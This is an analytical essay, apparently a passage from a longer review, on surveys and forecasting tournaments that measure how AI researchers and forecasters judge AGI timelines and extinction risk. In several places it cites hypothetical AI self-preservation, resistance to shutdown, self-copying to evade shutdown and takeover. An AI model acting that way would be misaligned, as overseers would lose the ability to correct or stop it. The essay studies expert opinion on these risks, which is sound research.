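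For one question, respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, assuming science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The question measures how likely respondents think HLMI is to be feasible by a given date, whatever the method. Someone who expects LLMs to get there in 2040 would give the same answer as someone who expects a successor to LLMs to get there that year.

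The question format also had a large effect. The combined answers of respondents who gave probabilities for listed dates reached even odds after 34 years, compared with 17 years for respondents who gave dates for listed probabilities. The two dates that Sarma and colleagues compared, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, also come from this survey. Grace and colleagues don't know why these dates are so far apart, but suspect that people read the two questions differently.

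The table shows four questions about catastrophe. Everyone was supposed to answer the question that assumes HLMI, and each person was also asked one of the other three, chosen at random. "Disempowerment" here means that humanity loses power in a way as permanent and severe as extinction.

| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad (for example, extinction), assuming HLMI exists at some point | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
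| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that they do so within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that people's inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Only the question that asks respondents to assume HLMI exists separates doubt about its danger from doubt about whether it will be built. Suppose one respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of ever existing and a 50% chance of causing human extinction if it does, while another is certain HLMI will exist and gives it a 5% chance of causing extinction. If they ignore the risk from lesser AI, both will put the chance that future AI causes extinction at 5%. When asked to assume HLMI exists, they will answer 50% and 5%, which shows that the second respondent doubts the danger more.

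The assumption removes doubt about whether HLMI will ever exist, but beliefs about technology still affect the answers. Respondents had to imagine how someone would build HLMI, so their answers average over r1 and r2. They also had to imagine when it would arrive. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2150 may assume that people will have learned to control it by then, and so give a lower number than if the question had specified 2030.

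Dividing the mean answer given without the assumption that HLMI will exist by the mean answer given with it does not produce a usable estimate of the chance that HLMI arrives. A person's total risk should normally be lower than their conditional risk, because HLMI might never exist, but here the means without the assumption are all higher. For example, dividing 16.2% by 9% gives 180%, which is not a possible probability.

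The discrepancy more likely comes from the format of the questions than from catastrophes caused by lesser AI. In the question that assumes HLMI, respondents divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and in the others they gave a single probability. Some may also have considered disempowerment less severe than an "extremely bad" outcome. Lesser AI is a poor explanation because, if HLMI had a 50% chance of ever existing, lesser AI would need a 23% chance of causing a catastrophe to bring the total to 16.2%. That would make it more than twice as dangerous as HLMI.

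The answers about control have a similar problem. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, but its mean estimate is about three points higher. Different people answered the two questions, but with so many respondents, chance would seldom produce a gap this large. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few points between two surveys may come from their wording rather than from a change in what researchers believe.

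The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a 5% chance, but one in ten gave it at least 25%, which pulled the mean up to 9%. Quoting the median as "what AI experts think" therefore hides a wide disagreement.

### Objections to the assumption and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who worked on its 2025 report, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI, because some researchers don't expect anyone to build it. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarming conclusions.

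Dietterich is right that a reporter who drops the assumption turns a conditional risk into a forecast. But people can accept an assumption to answer a question without believing it, and the survey could not otherwise have distinguished people who think HLMI would be safe from people who think it will never come. His objection also doesn't apply to the three questions that leave the assumption out. Someone who considers HLMI impossible could answer those with a number close to zero, and the medians were still 5% or 10%.

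His other criticism, that most respondents probably don't analyze the risk carefully, is harder to answer. They did not have to give reasons for their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction or what the AI could do. When two people answer 5%, one may be thinking of machines that seize power and the other of a government that uses AI to build a terrible weapon. They would then need different evidence to change their minds.

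Katja Grace, who led the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In *FAQ*, she grants that their forecasts are probably unreliable but argues that they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is a fair use of the survey, which shows that serious concern is common among AI researchers. That is a reason to investigate the danger, but only weak evidence of how large the danger is.

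Grace also says she can't tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, because the questions included disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes, and some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their comments. Marcus, who thinks literal extinction very unlikely but expects lesser catastrophes, could have given a fairly high answer. Headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity may therefore overstate what respondents meant.

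Critics have also suspected that worried people were more likely to take part, since only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers did. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found that among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. In the journal version of the study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups they compared had responded at similar rates.

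These checks make it unlikely that committed worriers produced the median, but they can't rule out that people who reject the whole subject did not take part, as Dietterich did not. When Grace invited non-respondents to give their reasons in 2024, only twelve replied, and two of them cited consequences they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues do not include the main conferences on AI ethics. The results describe researchers who publish at technical venues, and a survey of people who study AI's present harms might come out differently.

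People who aren't used to very small probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something tiny. In one experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace answers that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Also, people who had thought a lot about the subject did not give lower numbers. Her reply is persuasive when applied to AI researchers, since most of them use probabilities in their work, but repeating the experiment with researchers would provide better evidence.

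The answers are now three years old. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Because it changed that much in about a year, the survey's dates for HLMI are a poor guide to what the same researchers would say today. Its figures for conditional risk may be closer to their current views, since they did not depend on predicting the pace of progress.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the new results should be out soon. Results from 2024 would still predate most of what has changed.

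### What experts thought deep learning lacked in 2020

Numerical survey answers don't show why people doubt current methods. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about what might stop deep learning from producing high-level machine intelligence. They worked in computer science, including machine learning, and in philosophy, neuroscience, psychology and mathematics. She defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that performs like average adults on tests of the abilities needed for economically useful work, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts used.

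The experts named 40 limitations, some of which overlapped. Cremer then looked for issues that both optimists and pessimists about deep learning had used to support their views, and found five open questions:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Is their ability to handle new examples a reason for optimism about deep learning?
- Can deep learning build compact models of cause and effect?
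- Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Does a system need to learn by acting on a complex, real environment?

Cremer chose her experts for the variety of their arguments, so nobody can use the interviews to estimate how common each view was. "Optimist" and "pessimist" are also misleading labels for a reader interested in risk. One of her optimists expected incremental improvements in deep learning to lead to superintelligence, which a person could believe and be terrified by. A pessimist could still expect a different method to produce something just as dangerous soon. We also can't learn from the 40 limitations what a machine would do once somebody had overcome them.

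Some of the limitations are gone. One expert had listed an insufficient ability to build and take apart sentences by the rules of grammar, but chatbots could do both well by 2023. Planning has improved too, since LLM agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Other limitations lasted longer. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel still found in 2025 that AI systems couldn't learn continuously, lacked a structured memory of events, and had significant gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. Pessimists in Cremer's interviews also complained that deep learning needs too much data for each new skill. Developers have made a lot of progress by supplying that data, so the pessimists may have been right that deep learning is inefficient but wrong about how much this would hold it back.

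Cremer warned against using her results to judge progress more than a few years ahead, partly because the meaning of "deep learning" would change. It has changed a good deal, and the term now covers agents that reason at length and use other software.

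## Finding out how the beliefs combine in the same people

Surveys usually report one total for each question. We know that 76% of AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, but not whether those same people feared advanced AI. Finding out how often the three doubts go together requires asking the same people several questions and comparing each person's answers. Two projects come close to this: Field asked machine learning researchers to rate nine statements, and Vael Gates interviewed almost a hundred such researchers.

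### Field's nine statements

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from that programme.

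The statements came from objections researchers raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections and turned the nine main ones into claims people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
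| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
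| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

"Existing paradigms" is broader than LLMs, and respondents had to decide for themselves what it covered. The groups were also small, with probably only seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, since every average is a multiple of 1/7 for the first group and of 1/14 for the second.

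After rating the statements, each person read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One, by Stuart Russell, explained why advanced AI might pursue the wrong objectives. The others were Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

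### What the totals guarantee

Out of every 100 people who answered, 73 did not agree that existing paradigms can produce AGI, and 77 agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if the 23 who did not agree about concern were all among the 73, the other 50 would hold both positions. In general, if a share *a* of a group holds one belief and a share *b* holds another, the share holding both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

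So at least 50 of the 73, or 68%, thought that concern was right. Anyone who assumes that people who doubt current methods generally see nothing to be concerned about is wrong about this sample. But the totals can't show whether doubting current methods makes a person less concerned, because they fit all of these cases:

| People in both groups, out of 100 | Concerned, among the 73 who did not endorse existing paradigms | Concerned, among the 27 who did |
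|---|---|---|
| 50 (the minimum) | 68% | 100% |
| 56 (if the two answers were unrelated) | 77% | 77% |
| 73 (the maximum) | 100% | 15% |

In the first case, the doubters are the less concerned group. In the last, nearly everyone who trusts existing paradigms is unconcerned, like the invented person C. We also can't tell from the totals whether anyone like C took part. 27% endorsed existing paradigms and 43% called the risks overstated. Because these add up to less than 100%, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 27% of respondents.

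By the same arithmetic, at least 20% of respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% and 77% add up to 120%. At least 19% agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These answers can be consistent, because someone can think that the press exaggerates a real danger, or may have been thinking of terrorists using today's AI, since the statement about concern doesn't mention AGI. Agreeing with that statement is therefore only weak evidence that a respondent thinks the conditional risk is high, and the 50% is not the share of respondents who think advanced AI would be dangerous.

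The 73% also includes people who chose the neutral middle answer. Field doesn't report how many did, but with 27% giving a 4 or a 5, the average rating could be as low as 2.54 only if at least 36% gave a 1 or a 2. Since 36% and 77% add up to 113%, at least 13% of people must be in both groups. The real overlap is probably much larger, because the share who disagreed would be as low as 36% only if all of them disagreed strongly and nobody strongly agreed.

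Missing answers weaken the guarantee further. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final third of the survey, and the published correlations are consistent with about 82 sets of answers. Half of 82 is 41 people, or 37% of those who took part and under 4% of those invited. Grace calculated that the AI Impacts survey's median for extinction would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least concerned, because so few did. The same argument would fail for Field's survey, where about a fifth dropped out. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

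People also tend to agree with survey statements, especially ones as mild as "should be concerned". A team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone whose greatest worry is disinformation can still agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But this means the 77% doesn't measure how many researchers are preoccupied with catastrophe.

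### Which beliefs go together

Field also looked at which answers tended to go together and found two clusters. The "controllable tool" cluster includes the beliefs that AIs will be tools without goals, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the beliefs that AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned.

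These are clusters of beliefs, though, and one person can hold beliefs from both. Field drew a link between two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25. (A correlation of 0 means two answers are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means one can be predicted exactly from the other.) Suppose half of a group agrees with one statement, half agrees with another, and the correlation between them is 0.3. Then 65% of the people who agree with the first statement also agree with the second, compared with 35% of everyone else. With links this weak, many respondents must have held some beliefs from each cluster. By the earlier arithmetic, at least 14% agreed both that future AIs will be mere tools and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

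Field's diagram of these links shows the statement about existing paradigms outside both clusters. That would make sense if doubt about current methods had little to do with doubt about danger, but it doesn't establish this, because the paper doesn't report the statement's correlation with either of the two statements about catastrophic risk.

Confidence in existing paradigms had a correlation of −0.31 with agreement that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Respondents who doubted existing paradigms were somewhat more likely to think AGI too distant to matter, so some of them apparently accepted the linking premise that a successor is a long way off. But the correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the answers, so many doubters must have rejected that premise or been unsure.

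Thinking AGI is too far away, in turn, has a correlation of 0.33 with calling the risks overstated and −0.24 with saying that researchers should be concerned. These correlations are too weak to be chained together to conclude that doubt about methods leads people to think AGI is far away, and that this leads them to doubt the danger. If two statements have correlations *x* and *y* with a third, their correlation with each other can be anything within xy ± √((1 − x²)(1 − y²)). With x at −0.31 and y at 0.33, that range is about −1 to 0.8. People who doubted existing paradigms could therefore have been far more or far less likely than others to call the risks overstated.

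The group averages can't replace the missing correlation. Safety researchers trusted existing paradigms most and were the least likely to call the risks overstated, but there were about seven of them, and people often choose that job because they expect AGI soon and fear it. Academics and industry researchers hardly differed in how much they trusted existing paradigms. Field already has the answers needed to calculate the correlation.

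Field's finding that people with "tool" beliefs prefer shorter timelines is also easy to misread. It concerns when respondents want AGI built, not when they expect it. Overall, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. These preferences were almost unrelated to whether a person thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates conducted 97 interviews, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention risk.

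The three core questions came in a fixed order:

- When, if ever, will there be AGI, meaning systems general enough to do a job like a chief executive's?
- Is it true that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous?
- Is it true that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is dangerous?

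The second question is about alignment and the third about instrumental incentives. Of the 97 people, 96 answered the first question, 95 the second and 91 the third. The numbers fell partly because some conversations ran long on the earlier topics. At some point in the conversation, 73 people said that AGI would come, 55 accepted the alignment argument and 55 accepted the argument about incentives. From these totals alone, we can conclude only that at least 13 people accepted both arguments. The individual records show that about 30 did among the academics alone.

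In the records, people who accepted either argument usually expected AGI, but many who expected AGI did not accept the arguments. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a later analysis of the interviews by Gates, calls expecting AGI "approximately a prerequisite" for being concerned. That is a little too strong, since the correlation between expecting AGI and accepting each argument was under 0.3.

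It's odd that there was any connection, because both arguments are about what highly intelligent systems would do if they existed. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build one could still accept both arguments. Perhaps some interviewees answered the question about danger with their doubts about feasibility. Others may have had no patience with a hypothetical question, like Thomas Dietterich when he declined the AI Impacts survey.

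Gates's first question did not measure doubt about current methods, because it asked whether AGI would ever come by any method, even if progress hit a limit and required a paradigm shift. People raised that doubt only as a reason for their answers. Among the 21 who said only that AGI would never happen, the most common explanation was that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. Gates also heard from people who thought that deep learning would not be enough and that AGI would need a new paradigm. These are reasons to doubt current methods, but they don't explain why every later method would fail too. Other interviewees gave a more general reason, such as something special about human biology or creativity.

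Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation, and two of those dates were within 50 years. In an ordinary survey, all nine might have ticked "never". A single answer about feasibility may therefore reflect a person's opinion of today's systems more than a settled view of what is possible.

A few interviewees said that AGI would never happen because people would see how dangerous it was and stop the work. A survey that recorded only their "never" would group them with people who think AGI is technically impossible. Anyone who inferred their view of the danger from that answer would wrongly conclude that they don't consider AGI dangerous.

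The interviews may have changed some of the answers. Gates argued with interviewees who objected, and the analysis counted a person as accepting an argument if they ever called it valid, so a few people may have agreed only briefly or out of politeness. Gates was also less likely to ask people about working on alignment if they had already dismissed AGI or the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Of the 55 people with an answer to that question, 13 were potentially interested, which is 24% of those 55 but only 13% of everyone interviewed. Anyone who combines answers from interviews like these has to check who was asked each question.

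### Whether skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, experts would differ mainly in what they had read, and explaining the arguments would lead many of them to agree.

The main evidence is that few respondents knew the field's vocabulary. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Gates's third question. (The paper's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

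The connection with views about catastrophe is much weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Its correlation with saying researchers should be concerned was 0.09. With about 80 respondents, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.22 in either direction could easily be chance. People who knew about Markov random fields, a technical tool from statistics, were more likely to say AGI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. Some skeptics may know different things from the people who worry, rather than less.

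It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety leads to worry or results from it. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and some make it their career. The seven or so safety researchers rated the claim that the risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. The researchers also know the vocabulary much better, so they alone could account for a good part of the −0.23. Recalculating the figure without them would show whether reading matters for everyone else.

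Gates's interviews are a better test of the claim, because Gates explained the arguments before asking for an opinion. Slightly more than half of the interviewees who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the alignment argument after hearing it, compared with a little over 60% of those who knew the term. This difference fits Field's claim, but it is small, and 40 of the 95 people who answered never accepted the argument, even after an explanation and a debate. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* likewise found that people who had heard of AI safety or alignment were only slightly more sympathetic.

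Explanation did have some effect. Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees who answered a follow-up email said the conversation had lastingly changed their beliefs, though the email didn't ask in which direction. Field's reading experiment found no clear change, but each person read for less than five minutes, and only about twenty people per passage finished the survey. An experiment that small would miss a modest effect. Field takes the result as a sign that people's worldviews are hard to change, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they just haven't heard the arguments.

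Another explanation is that many researchers roughly understand the worry but are waiting for proof. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes the field as implicitly assuming that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence otherwise. This is one writer's impression, but several of the objections Gates heard are consistent with it. Some interviewees expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, and others expected companies to catch problems in testing before release. Both groups understood the argument and thought ordinary engineering would deal with it.

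Beliefs about timing also seem to matter at least as much as familiarity with the arguments for AI risk. In Field's survey, calling the risks overstated was more closely related to thinking AGI is too far away to worry about than to familiarity with instrumental convergence, though with so few respondents the difference could be chance. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the skepticism, but not most of it. Explaining instrumental convergence to a skeptic may therefore miss the real objection, which could be that AGI is a century away.

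## Splitting the gap between forecasters

Field and Gates recorded which statements and arguments people accepted. Forecasters give probabilities instead, so we can split their disagreement about the total risk into disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive and disagreement about what it would do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, has run two projects detailed enough to try this.

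### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, and specialists in threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

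The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts gave higher numbers than the superforecasters for every threat, but the difference was much greater for AI.

The two groups disagreed less about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late. But a five-year difference could hardly explain an eightfold difference in their estimates of the risk of extinction over the century.

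Some readers thought the participants had simply not understood each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes Scott Alexander's suspicion that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before. One participant complained that none of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. The institute designed its second project partly to test these explanations.

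### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The second project, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The organizers recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well) whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

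For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why AI matters so much and questioned experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

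The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse in which the human population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

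The gap narrowed by about five points, but the debate caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without causing extinction. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

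At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's account of the other's arguments mostly matched the other's own list. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics may therefore have missed part of that group's reasoning, but after a median of 80 hours, they can't have been as unfamiliar with the subject as many respondents in Field's survey.

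### Dividing the risk by the chance of powerful AI

In a survey about long-term outcomes, the participants also estimated the chance that nobody would develop "powerful AI" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave 10% and the median concerned participant 12%, so their chances that powerful AI will be developed by then are 90% and 88%. These are estimates of p + (1 − p)·q, the probability that some method succeeds by the date.

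Dividing each group's total risk by this probability gives its implied conditional risk:

- Skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%
- Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 23%

The skeptics thought powerful AI was slightly more likely than the concerned group did. If the concerned group had adopted the skeptics' estimate of 90%, its total would have risen to 20.5%, widening the gap. By this measure, almost none of the disagreement is about feasibility. The skeptics resemble the invented person C, whose total was low because of a different view of the danger.

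But dividing a group's median total by its median chance of powerful AI doesn't necessarily give its median conditional risk, because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question. We can still put limits on it. At least six of the 11 skeptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance or more, and no skeptic finished with a total above 2%, so at least six had a conditional risk of 2.2% or less. At least six concerned participants finished with a total of 20% or more, so their conditional risks were also at least 20% if we ignore catastrophes from lesser AI. The median concerned participant's conditional risk was therefore at least nine times the median skeptic's.

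The definition of powerful AI is a more serious problem, because a machine could beat people in 95% of domains and still depend on them for the rest. Many skeptics expected that dependence to last a long time. In the survey, forecasters also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

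Rosenberg and colleagues called some of the skeptics to find out what they expected in the four centuries between. The skeptics compared AI with self-driving cars, which could handle most situations long before they could handle all of them. They also expected physical skills to arrive later than mental ones, and thought AI would need those physical skills to control resources. Two thought AI could gain only so much from reading text, and said they would expect faster progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do. This is close to LeCun's view of LLMs.

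The median skeptic also saw a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that it would not be widely used, for example because of its cost or a collective decision. The median concerned participant gave this a 4% chance. The table shows how the implied conditional risk changes as the condition becomes stricter. The chances in the last row are invented, since participants were not asked to estimate the probability of displacement by 2100.

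| What has to happen by 2100 | Skeptics' chance | Concerned group's chance | Skeptics' conditional risk | Concerned group's conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 90% | 88% | 0.13% | 23% |
| Powerful AI is in wide use | 70% | 84% | 0.17% | 24% |
| AI displaces humans (invented chances) | 10% | 80% | 1.2% | 25% |

The concerned group's total is 167 times the skeptics'. With the invented chances, that ratio splits into an eightfold difference about whether displacement happens this century and a 21-fold difference about what follows. For timing to explain the whole gap, the skeptics would have to put the chance of displacement by 2100 at about 0.5%. That is possible, since their median date is 2450. One skeptic (alias James in the report) said he would see the risk quite differently if the question were about the next three centuries instead of this one.

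So the skeptics didn't doubt that AI would surpass people at most cognitive work this century. They may have doubted that it would become overwhelmingly powerful by then, but the survey can't show how much their confidence depended on that doubt. The institute later said that a question about something like superintelligence was among those it most wished it had asked. It began to address this gap in a pilot with METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (METR 2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how society would change in several hypothetical cases of faster AI progress.

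Other answers suggest that much of the disagreement was about the goals AI would have. The concerned group's median probability that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, about 800 times the skeptics'. For extinction caused by people deliberately using AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, an 18-fold difference. If the skeptics had only thought AI would be too weak to kill everyone, the gap between the groups should have been similar for both routes. The skeptics argued that few of the goals an AI might have would require killing everyone, and that training on human data would give it roughly human values. The concerned group replied that an AI with almost any goal might remove people to secure resources, or kill them as a side effect of using those resources.

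### Doubt about current methods on both sides

The 90% and 88% figures cover every possible method, so we can't tell from them how many participants expected today's methods to succeed. Nobody had to estimate p separately, but some mentioned the subject in their comments.

Gus, a skeptic at 0.5%, doubted that "simply scaling up existing AI models" would produce what he called sentience. He thought that would take new conceptual breakthroughs, which gave him a reason to think superintelligence might not arrive by 2100. Ume, a concerned participant who began at 60%, also thought that adding computing power to existing models would not be enough, but expected that "cleverly combining the ingredients that we already have" would be enough if computing power kept growing. Both could have been among the 76% in AAAI's survey, although Ume's initial estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 120 times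 Gus's.

Another skeptic thought current models were clearly very far from the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity. They still raised their forecast from 0.10% to 0.12%, because development might take an unexpected path in the 77 years left before 2100.

### How the researchers measured a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions about whether an event would happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer.

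Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and C the event in question. The value of information is:

VOI = P(C)·D(P(U|C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C))·D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. The function D measures how far a new probability *a* is from an old one *b*:

D(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The formula finds this distance for each possible answer and weights it by how likely the answer is. Because the formula uses base-10 logarithms, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than its size in percentage points would suggest.

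In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. These numbers fix her estimate if it doesn't happen, because her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%:

P(U|not C) = (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%

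The distance from 20% to 28% is 0.0080, and the distance from 20% to 15.7% is 0.0027. The value of information is therefore 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

To interpret this number, we need to compare it with the most Alice could learn. A perfect oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the question gives her 2.1% of the maximum. The comparison matters even more for the skeptics, because someone at 0.1% is already almost sure of the answer and even an oracle would be worth only 0.0034 to them.

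People with very low forecasts also can't expect to change their minds much. If a skeptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of evidence that would move them to 1%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2% to their forecast, twice what they gave. To be consistent, they could give such evidence at most a 10% chance. A skeptic who doesn't expect any news to change their mind may therefore be consistent, and can still change their mind a great deal if something unexpected happens.

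### What would change each group's mind

The table gives some of the strongest and weakest cruxes. The first number in each cell is the group's median probability that the event will happen by 2030, and the second is the median share of the maximum value of information.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5%; 1.15% | 30%; 0.43% |
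| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1%; 0.90% | 25%; 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20%; 0.45% | 40%; 0% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3%; 0% | 20%; 2.43% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2%; 0% | 11.5%; 2.04% |
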